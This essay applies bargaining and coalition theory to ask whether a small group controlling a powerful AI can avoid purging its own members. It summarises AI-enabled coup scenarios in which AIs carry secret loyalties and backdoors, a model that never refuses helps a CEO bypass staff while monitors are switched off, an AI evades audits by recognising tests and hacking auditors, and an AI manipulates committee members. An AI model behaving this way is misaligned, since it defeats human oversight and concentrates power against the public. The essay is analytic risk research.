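# Can a group that controls a powerful AI keep its members from overthrowing one another?

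## The group, its members' power and the problem of commitment

A ruling group is a small number of people who jointly control a powerful AI and the power it gives them. Like any government, it has enemies outside and can fall apart from within. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026), a survey of research on authoritarian rule, likewise distinguishes external threats (mass protests and revolutions) from internal ones (palace coups and the breakdown of the ruler's support coalition). An AI able to do the work of soldiers, police and officials would reduce the external threat, because the rulers would depend on far fewer people who might refuse an order. It is much less clear that the AI would reduce the internal threat, since the rulers might also need one another less.

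### Three people and one AI

In a simple example, three people, A, B and C, together control an AI far stronger than anyone else's. Each has something the others want. A is a general who commands troops or armed machines, B is a senior official who can issue orders that agencies treat as lawful, and C runs the company that built the AI and controls access to the model and the data centres that run it. They may have used the AI to seize power in a coup, or gained power lawfully through an emergency programme that nobody ended. Three executives of a single company, each holding part of the credentials for its best model, would face most of the same difficulties.

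A member's power weight measures how much force that member brings to a struggle, and a coalition's weight is the sum of its members' weights. Suppose A has a weight of 3, B has 4 and C has 5. A sub-coalition, or faction, is any part of the group that acts together. To expel the others, its weight must exceed a threshold, which in this example is half of the group's total. The total is 12, so a faction needs more than 6. No member has that alone, but every pair does, since A and B have 7, A and C have 8, and B and C have 9. C is the strongest member but is no safer than A, because any two members can expel the third.

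Adding up weights like this is crude. Access to a model is of little use without the chips to run it, so two members may be far stronger together than the sum of their weights. The weights can also change. If machines controlled by C replace A's soldiers, A's weight may soon fall from 3 to 1. The example has three members because the problem becomes interesting at roughly that size. *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2006) found that under a simple majority rule a group of three can be stable, while a group of two almost never is, and concluded that juntas of three should be more common than juntas of two.

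Three things can go wrong. In a withdrawal, one member stops cooperating. A might keep the troops in barracks or refuse to approve some use of the AI, but A remains in the group, with a weight of 3 and something to bargain with. In an expulsion, B and C act together to remove A, by arresting or killing A or cancelling A's access. This may happen only once, after which B and C rule together for decades. In an unraveling, those who remain keep expelling one another, possibly until one person is left. The remedies differ and can even conflict. If any two members can run the AI without the third, no single withdrawal can paralyse the group, but it is also easier for two members to expel the third.

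### Agreements that no court can enforce

A, B and C could agree to share power in fixed proportions and never try to overthrow one another. Business partners routinely make similar agreements, which work because a court stronger than any of the partners can enforce them.

A ruling group may have no outside authority to enforce its members' promises to one another. Partners in a coup can hardly sue over the division of the spoils. Company leaders can sue for a while, but the courts lose their hold on them as the AI makes them stronger than the police who would carry out a judgment. The group can't simply set up its own court either, because a body strong enough to make one member keep a promise to another could also make all of them do things they would rather not do. Boix and Svolik (2009) describe the same difficulty in ordinary dictatorships, where most rulers lack the resources to govern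 alone and so agree to share power with notables. No independent authority can guarantee that the ruler will divide the spoils as agreed, because such an authority would itself check the ruler's power.

The economist Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) singles out the "right" to be sued among the legal privileges of a corporation. Nobody would lend to a company that no creditor could take to court, so this right lets a company make promises that lenders can rely on. By this reasoning, a group that has risen above the law has lost the power to make promises that others can rely on, along with its legal restraints.

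Schelling, who reprinted the essay as a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), gave the example of a kidnapper who would like to let a prisoner go. The prisoner would gladly promise silence in exchange for freedom, but once free will have every reason to go to the police. The kidnapper can foresee this, and so keeps the prisoner. Game theorists call this backward induction, which means working out what the last person to act will do and using that to work out the choice before it. Schelling's grim solution is for the prisoner to confess to some act that would expose the prisoner to blackmail, or to commit one in front of the kidnapper. Partners in a coup have a similar bond from the start, since each could denounce the others, but it binds them only while there is still somebody to denounce them to.

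Situations like the kidnapper's are commitment problems. Everyone involved would prefer to make a bargain, but it fails because at least one of them would later have reason to break it and cannot convince the others that they would keep it.

### Why they might fight over what they could share

None of this yet explains why the members would fight. Fighting would harm them, and they could instead split whatever they would be fighting over. The political scientist James Fearon put this puzzle at the centre of the study of war. His *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) imagines two parties dividing $100. Either can start a fight, which costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the $100. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each of them (half of $100, less the $20), so both do better with any split that gives each of them between $30 and $70. The argument rests on some assumptions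 that Fearon thought mild, chiefly that the prize can be divided and that neither party likes gambling for its own sake.

Fearon found two good explanations for why rational parties would still fight. One is that each side has private information about its own strength and a reason to misrepresent it. Before the war of 1904, Japan could not convince Russia of its military strength, partly because revealing how it planned to win would have made winning harder. A member of a ruling group who has a hidden way into the AI is in the same position, because the others would close it as soon as they learned of it.

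The other answer is the commitment problem, which can lead parties to fight even when they know everything about each other. Fearon's illustration is a pair of gunslingers in a town with no sheriff. Each would rather live in peace than face a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Adding some invented numbers to the $100 example shows how this leads to a fight. Suppose that whoever strikes first wins 80 per cent of the time.

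| | The other waits | The other strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **You wait** | $50 | $0 |
| **You strike** | $60 | $30 |

Each side does better by striking, whatever the other does. Both therefore strike and get $30 each, although they could have had $50 each. Mutual attack is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only combination of choices in which no player could gain by changing course alone. In *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, Myerson (2009) calls an equilibrium "a complete prediction" because it specifies what every player does. Peace is not an equilibrium here, because either side could get $60 by attacking first. Splitting the $100 differently would not help, because each side would need at least $60 to have no reason to attack.

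Repetition usually solves such dilemmas, because people who will meet again can cooperate knowing that each can punish a betrayal the next time. Fearon points out that this does not work for the gunslingers, however long they expect to live side by side, because the victim of a successful attack cannot retaliate. That matters a great deal for a ruling group, where expulsion is meant to be permanent. Fearon doubted, though, that the pure form of this trap explains many wars between states. Even in July 1914, when European leaders held extreme views about the advantage of striking first, they did not reason that someone would always want to attack whatever settlement they reached. More plausibly, that advantage shrinks the set of workable bargains and so makes other quarrels more dangerous. It is unclear whether Fearon's doubt also applies to a ruling group, because a member might lose everything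 overnight if a password is cancelled, whereas states mobilise armies in view of their neighbours.

Fearon thought another commitment problem, which arises when power is shifting, was more important in practice. Explaining it requires the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a payoff one period from now counts today. With a discount factor of 0.9, a dollar next year is worth 90 cents now, and a dollar every year forever, starting today, is worth $10.

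Suppose two members divide a benefit worth 1 each year. The declining member would win a fight today with a probability of 60 per cent, but from next year on with only 40 per cent. Each year the rising member proposes a split, and the declining member accepts it or fights. The winner of a fight keeps the whole benefit for ever, which is worth 10, but fighting reduces the declining member's payoff by 1, whoever wins. Backward induction starts with next year, when fighting will be worth 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3 to the declining member. The rising member will then need to offer only 0.3 a year to prevent a fight. That stream is worth 2.7 today, so even if the rising member gives up the entire benefit this year, the declining member gets only 3.7 from peace. Fighting now is worth 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5, so the declining member fights. A steady split of 55 to 45 in the declining member's favour would have left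 both better off than war. The rising member would willingly promise that split today, but would have no reason to keep the promise next year.

In Fearon's notation, war follows when δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)², where δ is the discount factor, p₁ and p₂ are the rising side's chances of winning before and after the shift, and c is the declining side's cost of war. Patience makes war more likely here, though it usually helps people cooperate. As δ approaches 1, c(1 − δ)² approaches zero, so even a small lasting shift is enough to cause war. In Fearon's account, the declining side fights to avoid the peace it would have to accept once its rival had grown stronger, even if it does not fear a later attack.

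### Ways of binding oneself

If members can't believe one another's promises, they need a way to make them believable. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines a commitment as binding oneself to a course of action so that backing out is impossible or would leave one worse off. A commitment is credible when others believe that the person will follow through, and a commitment device is whatever binds the person. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes soft devices, which attach a penalty to breaking one's word, from hard ones, which remove the option, as when an invading army burns its boats.

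Schelling's best-known commitment device depends on a third party. A buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. Simply refusing to pay more would not convince the seller, so the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if the price goes above $16,000. Paying even slightly more would then cost the buyer over $21,000 in all, which is more than the house is worth to them, and a seller who knows this has to take the offer or lose the sale. Schelling also saw that the seller could pay the third party a modest sum to call off the bet. Such a commitment is only as reliable as the third party who enforces it, and a ruling group has few outsiders it could ask to do so.

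The example also shows that a commitment need not be friendly, since the buyer uses it to take nearly the whole gain from the sale. Schelling imagined a society in which only some people belong to a cult whose oaths cannot be broken. Its members have the advantage in every negotiation, because only they can bind themselves to an offer.

The most useful kind of commitment for keeping the peace is a conditional one, a binding promise whose content depends on what others do or have bound themselves to do. In the table above, an unconditional promise never to attack would invite an attack. When one side instead binds itself to keep the peace if and only if the other does, the other side gets $50 for peace or $30 for a fight in which both strike, so it does better by keeping the peace. Dafoe and colleagues make the same argument about the prisoner's dilemma, the standard game with this structure,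 and add that conditional commitments are typically much harder to construct than unconditional ones. In a ruling group, the commitment device would also have to respond before a surprise attack succeeded, because otherwise the attacker would still collect $60.

### Four views and three questions

There are four views on whether a group that controls a powerful AI can hold together. The first is that it shrinks to a single ruler, because any faction strong enough to expel the rest has a reason to do so, and this remains true after each expulsion. The second is that mutual fear holds it together, because members who could expel a colleague can see that they might be next. The third is that an AI with the power to carry out the members' agreement and punish breaches could make their promises binding without an outside court. The fourth is that the group should divide control of the AI so that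 no faction can use it against the others, rather than rely on promises.

These views differ on three questions. The first is how fast AI shifts power within the group. Powell (2006) found that large, rapid shifts can make bargaining break down in a range of commitment problems, so mutual fear may restrain members only while the balance of power changes slowly. The second is whether the ability to commit protects the whole group or helps one faction against the rest. Hammond and colleagues call that ability "dual-use" because whatever makes promises credible can also make threats credible, and B and C could bind themselves to each other against A. The third is whether members can trust an AI to enforce their agreement when it might have a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve one of them.

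## The view that the group shrinks to one ruler

The economist Gordon Tullock gave the classic argument for this view in *Autocracy* (1987). Coups often leave power with a junta, a council of the people who carried them out. Tullock argued that sooner or later one member tries to gain more power than the rest. Either that member becomes dictator, or the others remove the offender and the process repeats in the smaller junta. According to Dominic Ricottone's wiki summary of the book, such councils almost always collapse into rule by a single autocrat.

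The argument depends little on how likely each attempt to take over is to succeed. Suppose a junta has five members, nobody new joins, and each attempt has a one in four chance of success. If a successful plotter removes everyone else and a failed plotter is removed, a single ruler is left after at most four attempts, and after fewer than three on average. If attempts succeed less often, the group is more likely to shrink one member at a time instead of all at once, but it still ends up with one ruler.

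The members also do not have to be unusually ambitious to turn on one another. Magaloni (2017), in *Credible Power-Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule*, argues that dictators who cannot commit to sparing their "loyal friends" live in permanent danger from the ruling elite, because loyalty then does not protect those friends. A member with no wish to rule alone might still strike first because waiting seems more dangerous.

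The argument works only if attempts keep coming and nobody fills the empty seats. If someone tries only once every twenty years, the members may die of old age before the group has shrunk much. Members who foresee the later rounds may also refuse to start the first, and the view that mutual fear holds a group together relies on this reply. A junta that loses the head of its air force will normally appoint another, since somebody has to run the air force, but AI could remove the need to appoint anyone.

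### Replacing the allies

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out the AI version of the argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI. They point out that even dictators have always relied on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse an order. Soldiers often refuse to help with coups. AI that outperforms human experts, together with robots that can do physical work, would let a ruler do without these people.

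Most of the report is about how a small group could overthrow a state, but the same reasoning applies within the group. A coup leader might start with human supporters and later replace all of them with loyal AI systems, "including their closest allies". Those allies had been safe because the leader would have had trouble managing without them, not because the leader was grateful.

Suppose the troops of A, the general, are worth 40 a year to C, the company head, who gives A 25 a year in return. C gains 15 a year from the alliance. C then acquires machines that do the same work for 2 a year. Without A, C would now gain 38 a year, which is 23 more than before. With a discount factor of 0.9, an extra 23 a year for ever is worth 230 today. Before C had the machines, it would have lost 15 a year by removing A, even without a fight. Now C gains by removing A unless it would lose more than 230 in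 the fight.

This also fixes the weak point in Tullock's argument, because C has no reason to appoint another general. But it depends on the machines obeying C. If they obeyed the general, A, then A could do without the others instead.

### Three risk factors inside the group

Forethought identifies three ways advanced AI would make coups easier: AI that is openly loyal to one leader, AI with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the most capable systems. Some of these are more dangerous to the members of a ruling group than others.

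A leader gets openly loyal AI by using an official position to insist on it. In one of the report's illustrations, a military under pressure from a foreign rival buys robots to replace its soldiers. The head of state argues that the robots should obey the commander-in-chief, and the developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. The public now has an army that might not refuse an illegal order. The change also takes away most of a general's power, which came from the soldiers' obedience. This happens without anyone expelling the general, who may even have approved the purchase.

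An AI workforce's loyalty to a leader endangers the other members only if it is loyalty to that one person. The report describes AI workforces loyal to "one or a few" people, and a workforce that obeyed only joint orders from A, B and C would threaten everyone except them. The danger to members therefore depends largely on whose order the AI follows when they disagree, which a rushed deployment tends to leave undecided.

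Secret loyalties are worse for the other members because the group can still look balanced. Forethought compares an AI with a secret loyalty to a human spy, because it would pursue its real master's interests flexibly and in new situations, while a simple backdoor only makes a model misbehave on a few chosen inputs. The most likely culprit is an executive at a leading AI project, who could have AI researchers build the loyalty into the next model. Each model would then build it into its successor, until the models were running weapons.

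In the three-person group, C's official weight is 5 out of 12, and A and B believe their combined 7 is enough to stop C. If the machines that replaced A's soldiers secretly obey C, A's 3 also belongs to C. C's actual weight is then 8, above the threshold of 6, and A and B will find out only when they try to resist.

Exclusive access means a few people have much better AI than everyone else for designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people or breaking into computers. Executives or officials could demand such access for security or productivity reasons. Within a ruling group, a member with a better model than the others could ask it which colleague to win over first, or how to get around controls meant to require everyone's consent.

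One of the report's scenarios comes close to describing this. A small circle of officials, including the president, keeps the most advanced hacking AI for itself. When the legislature opposes the president, he uses the AI to seize control of enough military robots to impose martial law, disbands the legislature and announces that he is sole leader. The other officials had the same access, but the scenario doesn't mention them again. Forethought doesn't explain why none of them resisted or tried the same thing first, which is what matters most for whether the group shrinks to one ruler.

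The risk factors reinforce one another. In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson said the obvious use of exclusive access would be to get advice on placing loyal AI systems throughout the government and the military. He thought it "a lot less clear" that a head of state who had exclusive access but no such systems could carry out a coup. That might be possible if a superintelligent AI could rapidly design and build new weapons in a few automated factories, but he treated this case as more speculative.

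Davidson also explained why a plotter might need much less than half of the available force. He drew on *Seizing Power*, in which Naunihal Singh argues that soldiers in a coup mainly want to end up on the winning side. The plotters therefore try to make everyone expect them to win. One common tactic is to gather the senior commanders, announce that all of them have already agreed to the coup, and count on nobody objecting. With AI forces, Davidson suggested, a secretly loyal tenth could be enough if the rest were built to do nothing in a constitutional crisis.

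This makes a simple sum of the weights look too reassuring, since a faction below the threshold could still win if most of the opposing force stayed idle. But the trick with the commanders probably works less well within a very small group, because A can just call B, while a thousand officers cannot safely ask one another what they think. A call to B may not be safe either, though, if C's AI runs the phone system.

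### A company chief who takes over quietly

The most detailed account of one person gaining power over everyone else is AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*. It is a scenario, so it can show how this might happen but is not evidence that it would. The story follows the head of OpenBrain, a fictional company several months ahead of its rivals. At nearly every step, other people could have stopped him.

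In July 2027 the CEO expects the government to take control of the company soon, and wonders whether he could make its AIs secretly loyal to him. He lacks the technical skill to do it and doesn't dare ask his engineers, any of whom might refuse or report him. But he has access to a version of the company's model, Agent-3, that never refuses a request and keeps no record of its conversations. He can therefore bypass the engineers, who never learn that they could have stopped him. Whoever let a single executive use an unmonitored model could have prevented this by refusing, which would have seemed like routine caution at the time.

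The plan still needs human help in August. Copies of Agent-3 and its predecessor, Agent-2, monitor the company's systems and report anything suspicious to staff on the security and alignment teams (alignment is the work of giving an AI the goals its developers intend). The CEO has quietly collected many permissions, and he asks a few submissive employees on those teams for the rest. He tells them it is for a confidential investigation into insider threats, which is believable because the company has just discovered Chinese spies. These employees are best placed to stop him. They could ask for a second signature or mention the request to another team, but none does, partly because the teams have mostly stopped talking to one another.

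Copies of Agent-3 retrain the company's AIs on corrupted data while the monitors are switched off. The next model, Agent-4, appears to follow the company's published rules but serves the CEO. The alignment team has a chance to catch the change in testing but misses it.

A ruling group forms only now, when the president sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company representatives. The committee makes decisions by vote and takes away the CEO's special access, so on paper he is one member among several. A few of the others consider seizing more power for themselves, but the CEO's AI, Agent-4, talks them out of it by exaggerating the risks. Agent-4 is thus producing the fear that keeps the peace on the committee, and the CEO does not share that fear, although it appears to be mutual.

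In early 2028 the committee helps persuade the government to give OpenBrain the computing power of rival American companies. The heads of those companies distrust the CEO and demand that their own AIs examine his, which is the most serious challenge he faces from his peers. The government agrees to the audit, but by then an even stronger model, Agent-5, can recognise the tests, disguise its internal workings and hack the auditors' equipment. The audit finds nothing wrong, but the rivals remain suspicious. They are somewhat envious, and the committee attributes their suspicion to that. Nobody wants to stop using the best available AI during a race with China.

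The Pentagon has the last real chance to intervene. It is wary of putting Agent-5 directly into weapons and asks it to build narrower systems instead, but misses the backdoors Agent-5 leaves in the code. The CEO could probably launch a military coup at this point but sees no need to. He replaces the president's advisers one at a time with his own loyalists, and the president becomes a figurehead.

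The committee doesn't shrink through repeated purges as Tullock's junta does, because the CEO had in effect won before it first met. Its members mostly keep their titles but have no power left. If events went this way, counting expulsions would be a poor way to tell whether a group had shrunk to one ruler. A handful of employees had a better chance of stopping the CEO the previous summer than anyone on the committee did.

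AI Futures Project openly states the story's assumptions. Developers can give AIs the goals they want, nobody can reliably check what goals an AI has, one company is far ahead of the rest, and its CEO is hungry for power. The project acknowledges that the first two assumptions are hard to reconcile, since it is hard to see how developers could be sure of instilling goals they cannot check. The CEO could not tell a loyal AI from one that was only using him until it turned on him, so he would need to be unreasonably confident to go ahead.

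The project's members guess that the chance of a CEO using AI to become dictator is between 2 and 20 per cent, if AIs do not take over themselves. Their estimates are higher when they also count takeovers by a group of conspirators. They aren't sure whether one person or a small group is the more likely threat. A group would have more ways into the company's systems and leave fewer people outside the plot to expose it, but powerful AI might make human partners largely unnecessary.

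### The committee in AI 2027

An earlier scenario from the same project, AI 2027, describes a committee closer to the ruling groups considered here. In one of its two endings, the government merges the leading American AI companies. By late 2027 the people in charge are five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the president. They have large egos and many old quarrels, and a few of them fantasise about taking over the world.

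None of them acts on it. Some have moral objections. Others would do it, but worry that the AIs would betray them, or that their allies would lose their nerve and do so. A secret loyalty is also harder to hide in this version of events, because the company has gone back to models that reason in readable English. The committee then makes plotting more difficult by giving every member, with their staff and AI assistants, access to the logs of all conversations with the AI. Changes to the document that governs the AI's behaviour need everyone's approval.

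This scenario therefore only half supports the view that the group shrinks. It includes the motive and the means for a purge, but the story never describes a fight within the committee. In the project's view, the committee cannot hold such power indefinitely alongside a working democracy. It must eventually either give the power up or use it to end democracy, "possibly after having purged some of its members". The fight would probably have taken place in 2028, when the AI was already good enough to foresee all this. One reader of the later CEO scenario asked for a version in which a power struggle breaks out inside the committee.

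Even the purge that AI 2027 mentions would leave a smaller committee in charge, and further expulsions need not follow. Disagreement could also spread power to more people. Members who favoured democracy might alert Congress, and a divided committee could not turn all of its AIs against the public. Tullock's argument rules this out by assuming that the losers of a struggle have nobody outside the group to turn to. But the committee's history and the story of the CEO are both forecasts written as fiction, so the members' restraint is no better evidence for mutual fear than the CEO's success is for one-man rule.

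### Three things that have to be true

The view is right only if partners stop being useful, a first strike succeeds, and the preparations for it stay hidden. Each of these could happen, but each is less certain than it appears in the scenarios.

Partners will not all become useless at the same time. Forethought does not expect full automation to happen overnight, and partners can contribute things other than work, such as legal authority. B's signature makes an order lawful, and an AI that could draft the order would still lack the authority to issue it. This protects B only as long as other people, or the machines that have replaced them, require orders to be lawful.

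Another difficulty with this view is that a partner who has nothing left to contribute may also pose no threat. C might then let A retire in comfort, much as the fictional CEO leaves the president in office. If AI makes a society enormously rich, a general's pension would be a small expense, and paying it would avoid a fight. C has the strongest reason to strike when A has become unnecessary but can still do harm, for instance because A holds one of the keys to the AI or could reveal what the group has done, but that period might be short. The view is more convincing as a claim that one person ends up with the power than as a prediction that everybody else is arrested or killed.

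Whether a first strike would succeed depends partly on how many of the weapons the plotter controls. Davidson pointed out in AXRP's interview that military AI will be made up of different systems, perhaps hundreds of them controlling hundreds of kinds of equipment. A company that wanted hidden control of them all would have to build it in while contractors and the armed forces reviewed the designs. He didn't know whether this could be done and thought it might be very hard. A plotter who controlled only some of the weapons could still succeed if the rest stayed idle, but would have to be confident of that in advance, and the penalty for being wrong is the other part of Tullock's argument.

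Davidson had most doubts about secrecy. A company might train a secretly loyal model without being caught at first, but somebody could test a stored copy five years later with a better method. Employees might run tests that the plotter had not expected, and the plotter would have to delete records of the training data. He suggested that the risk of getting caught might be the main consideration for most of the period in which AI was improving itself. Ideally, the plotter would have help from both the team that trains the model and the team that tests it, but each extra accomplice might talk. Access to the tests could replace help from the testers, since the plotter could then train the model to pass them.

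A head of state has less need for secrecy because, as Davidson described it, a president can openly demand obedient AI and claim a legitimate reason for it. But the other members of the group can see this too. A general who watches obedient robots replace the army has some warning, and may decide to act while there are still soldiers to command. Plotting openly therefore gives up the surprise that a first strike relies on, while plotting in secret means overcoming the technical obstacles. To avoid both problems, a plotter would need colleagues who didn't recognize the threat from the robots or couldn't agree on how to respond.

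Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 per cent, a figure he called "very made up". He imagined a couple of uncertain steps, each with a chance of perhaps 40 per cent, which multiply to 16 per cent. He then wondered whether the total should be higher, because a coup could come through either a company or a president. His estimate covers coups by groups as well as by individuals, so it does not show how many of the people who took power together would still share it a few years later.

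## The view that fear of being next holds the group together

Tullock's juntas shrink because nobody in them thinks more than one purge ahead. Suppose A does. B asks A to help remove C, but A sees that B, with a weight of 4 against A's 3, could then remove A without anyone's help. A therefore refuses, and C stays in the group even if neither A nor B likes or trusts C. A group like this can last without loyalty or law, as long as every plot needs the help of someone who would be the next to be removed.

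In *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008), the economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin developed this idea into a theory that predicts who will be left when the purges stop, for any distribution of power among the members.

### A game of proposals and purges

In the game, each member has a fixed weight that everybody knows. A member chosen at random proposes a coalition, which must include the proposer and can be the whole group. The people named then vote one after another, and those left out count as voting against. The proposal passes if the yes votes carry more than a threshold share of the group's total weight. The threshold can be one half or higher, and the examples below use one half.

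If the proposal passes, everyone outside the named coalition loses all power for good. The survivors start again with a new proposer, and the threshold now applies to their smaller total. If the proposal fails, another member who has not yet had a turn is picked at random. The game ends when the members approve the current group, or when everyone has had a turn and no proposal has passed. Those who are left divide a fixed prize in proportion to their weights, and the expelled get nothing. Each round also slightly reduces the participants' payoffs, mainly to stop them from purging in several steps when one would do.

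No player can make a binding promise. A and B may agree to rule together once C has gone, but the rules then let B propose a government of one, and B has enough weight to pass it.

Suppose A, B and C have weights of 3, 4 and 5. If B proposes a coalition of A and B, both have to vote yes, because neither alone has more than 6, half the total weight. A votes no, foreseeing that B, who outweighs A, would remove A in the next round. If C proposes a coalition with A or B, the partner votes no for the same reason, since C outweighs either of them. The stronger member of each pair would welcome the coalition, but the weaker one refuses, so all three stay. A gets a quarter of the prize, B a third and C five twelfths.

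These voting games can also have equilibria in which people vote against a proposal they would all like, because everyone expects it to fail and no single vote can change the outcome. Acemoglu and colleagues exclude these equilibria by considering only those in which people vote as if their vote might matter. They prove that the same group then survives no matter who makes the first proposal, unless some weights happen to tie.

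### Which groups are stable

Acemoglu and colleagues also reached their answer another way, from four axioms about what a reasonable prediction would look like. The inclusion axiom is that some ruling coalition always emerges and all its members come from the original group. The power axiom is that this coalition holds more than the threshold share of the original group's weight. The self-enforcement axiom is that the coalition would also survive if it were the starting group, so it cannot be one that would immediately begin another purge. The rationality axiom is that if several coalitions meet these conditions, the one with the least total weight prevails.

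That last axiom follows from self-interest. Two coalitions that each hold more than half of the weight must have members in common. These members get a larger share in the lighter coalition, because the prize is divided among less total weight, and the heavier coalition can't win without them.

The axioms lead to one recursive rule. A group is stable unless it contains a smaller group that is both strong enough to expel the rest and itself stable. Each group's stability therefore depends on that of smaller groups, down to a single person, who is stable by definition. A group of two is unstable because the stronger member holds more than half of their combined weight. A group of three is stable unless one member outweighs the other two together, because every pair inside it is unstable.

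Suppose D, with a weight of 10, joins A, B and C. The total is now 22, so a faction needs more than 11. D could reach that with any one partner, but D outweighs any two of the others combined (B and C together have only 9), so nobody can safely accept an offer from D. A, B and C together have 12, which is enough to expel D, and they already know that they are stable as a trio, so they expel D, the strongest member. A's share rises from 14 to 25 per cent, B's from 18 to 33 and C's from 23 to 42.

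In a group with weights of 2, 4, 7 and 10, the others expel the weakest member instead. The three weaker members have 13 of the total weight of 23, enough to expel the member with 10. But the member with 7 would then outweigh the other two and rule alone, so those two refuse. The members with 4, 7 and 10 can expel the member with 2 and stop there, because even the member with 10 would not outweigh the other two, who have 11 between them.

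If the strongest member's weight rises from 10 to 12, the members with 4 and 7 can no longer hold that person in check by themselves and need the help of the member with 2. All four therefore stay, and the weakest member is now safe because the strongest is a greater threat to the others.

Egorov and Sonin give the example of a group of five with weights of 3, 4, 5, 10 and 20, which has been used to represent the Soviet leadership under Stalin. The four weaker members have 22 out of 42, just enough to expel the strongest. But the member with 10 would then be in D's position, facing three colleagues who could safely expel him. If he refuses to join for that reason, the other three have only 12, which is too little to expel the strongest. Here the fear of being next protects the most powerful member, and the protection depends entirely on the second most powerful.

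### Why a member might want less power

D's fate suggests that power can be a liability. The table shows what happens to a fourth member who joins A, B and C, depending on that member's weight.

| Fourth member's weight | Who remains | Fourth member's share |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The members with 2, 3 and 4 | 22 per cent |
| 6 | The members with 3, 4 and 5 | Nothing |
| 10 | The members with 3, 4 and 5 | Nothing |
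| 13 | The member with 13 | Everything |

A newcomer with a weight of 2 is an attractive ally, because the prize is then divided over less total weight. A newcomer with 6 or 10 would take a large share and is not strong enough to resist being removed. Only someone who outweighs all the others together is safe. A member with a weight of 10 would therefore gain by giving most of it up, if the others could be sure it was gone. That would be hard to show if the weight came from access to an AI model, since the member might have kept a copy. The member might also be tempted to try to get from 10 to 13 before the others could meet.

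### Groups that break when one person joins or leaves

Under majority rule, adding or removing a single member always makes a stable group unstable. If two stable groups with no members in common merge, the merged group is unstable, because one of the two must be heavier and can expel the other and remain stable. A single person counts as a stable group, so adding one person to a stable group makes it unstable. Removing one person also makes it unstable, because if the remaining members were stable on their own, adding that person back would produce an unstable group, but the original group was stable.

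This makes fear an unreliable way to hold the group together. If A dies of a heart attack, C outweighs B and rules alone. B, who would gladly have removed C, therefore has a strong interest in keeping A alive. Appointing a successor to A helps only if the successor has a suitable weight before C acts.

The same reasoning determines which group sizes are stable when the members have nearly equal votes. A group of one is stable, but a group of two is not. A group of three is stable because no pair inside it would be. Groups of four, five or six are unstable because each contains three people who can expel the others and stay together. In a group of six, these are three members who have more votes than the other three. In a group of seven, at least four people would have to act together to expel the rest, and the remaining group of four, five or six would be unstable. Seven is therefore stable,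 and the next stable sizes are 15 and 31, each twice the previous size plus one. Egorov and Sonin show that with exactly equal votes the stable sizes become 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, since neither of two equal members can outvote the other.

Neither list should be taken too literally, since the weights 2, 4, 7 and 12 make a stable group of four and Stalin's weights make a stable one of five. The sizes are more useful as a warning that a group of seven may be safe and a group of six may not be, for reasons unrelated to how well the members get on.

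### How patient the members have to be

In the 2008 game nobody collects anything until the purges are over, so a brief spell of greater power is worth nothing. Real members would enjoy it while it lasted. Suppose the group divides a prize of 1 in every period. A can stay and receive 3/12 each time, or join B, receive 3/7 for one period, and then lose everything when B turns on A. With a discount factor of δ, staying is worth (3/12)/(1 − δ). Ignoring the small cost of a purge, betrayal pays when

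3/7 > (3/12)/(1 − δ),

which means when δ is below 5/12, or about 0.42.

The fraction 5/12 is also C's share of the group's power, because A's own weight cancels out of the inequality. A partner who expects to be expelled one period later will still join a plot if the discount factor is lower than the victim's share of the total weight. A plot against B is therefore tempting only if the discount factor is below 4/12, and one against A only if it is below 3/12. Impatience is most dangerous to the strongest member, because removing that person frees the most power for the others to enjoy in the meantime.

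The discount factor of 0.42 covers the time between the first purge and the second, though it would be extraordinarily low for a single year. With an ordinary discount factor of 0.9 a year, A does better by joining B if their partnership will last nine years before B ends it. Political danger has a similar effect to impatience. If A thinks there is only a 45 per cent chance that any of them will still be in power next year, whatever they do to one another, then the effective annual discount factor is 0.9 × 0.45, or about 0.41, and A does better by joining B even if the partnership lasts only one year.

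*Do Juntas Lead to Personal Rule?* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2009) shows that sufficiently short-sighted players end up with one ruler. In any group with no ties in power, everyone except the weakest member can form a majority, and each of them gets a larger share once the weakest has gone. Members who care only about the current period will therefore always agree to some such purge, and then to another. The same game leads to the outcome Tullock predicted when players are impatient, and to the one predicted by the theory of mutual fear when they are patient. Which prediction is right depends partly on how soon members expect the next purge and how much they mind it.

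### When nobody knows who would win

A refuses B's offer because A knows that B would win a fight between them. Suppose instead that each one's chance of winning is proportional to their weight, 3/7 for A and 4/7 for B, and that the winner takes the entire future prize, worth 1. A gets a quarter by staying, but joining the plot gives A a 3/7 chance of everything, which is worth about 0.43 to someone who doesn't mind risk. B's 4/7 chance is worth about 0.57, compared with a third for staying. Both now want to expel C, so the fear of being next no longer protects C, even though the weights haven't changed.

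Fear deters A again if losing is bad enough. Let L be the extra harm the loser suffers, such as prison or death, measured as a fraction of the whole prize. A then joins only if 3/7 − (4/7)L is more than 1/4, which is true when L is below 5/16, or about 31 per cent. Most people would presumably rate their own death as worse than that, though a comfortable exile might well fall below it. If a ruling group treats its losers kindly, as C might treat A in a very rich society, its members therefore have a little less to fear from joining a plot.

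Overconfidence can do the same damage. If A and B each believe they would beat the other, both will join the plot, and one of them will be wrong. Hidden power is worse because it makes the members' calculations irrelevant. If A's machines secretly obey C, as in the earlier example, C can act alone at any time, and A's refusal to plot with B protects only C.

### Members who need each other

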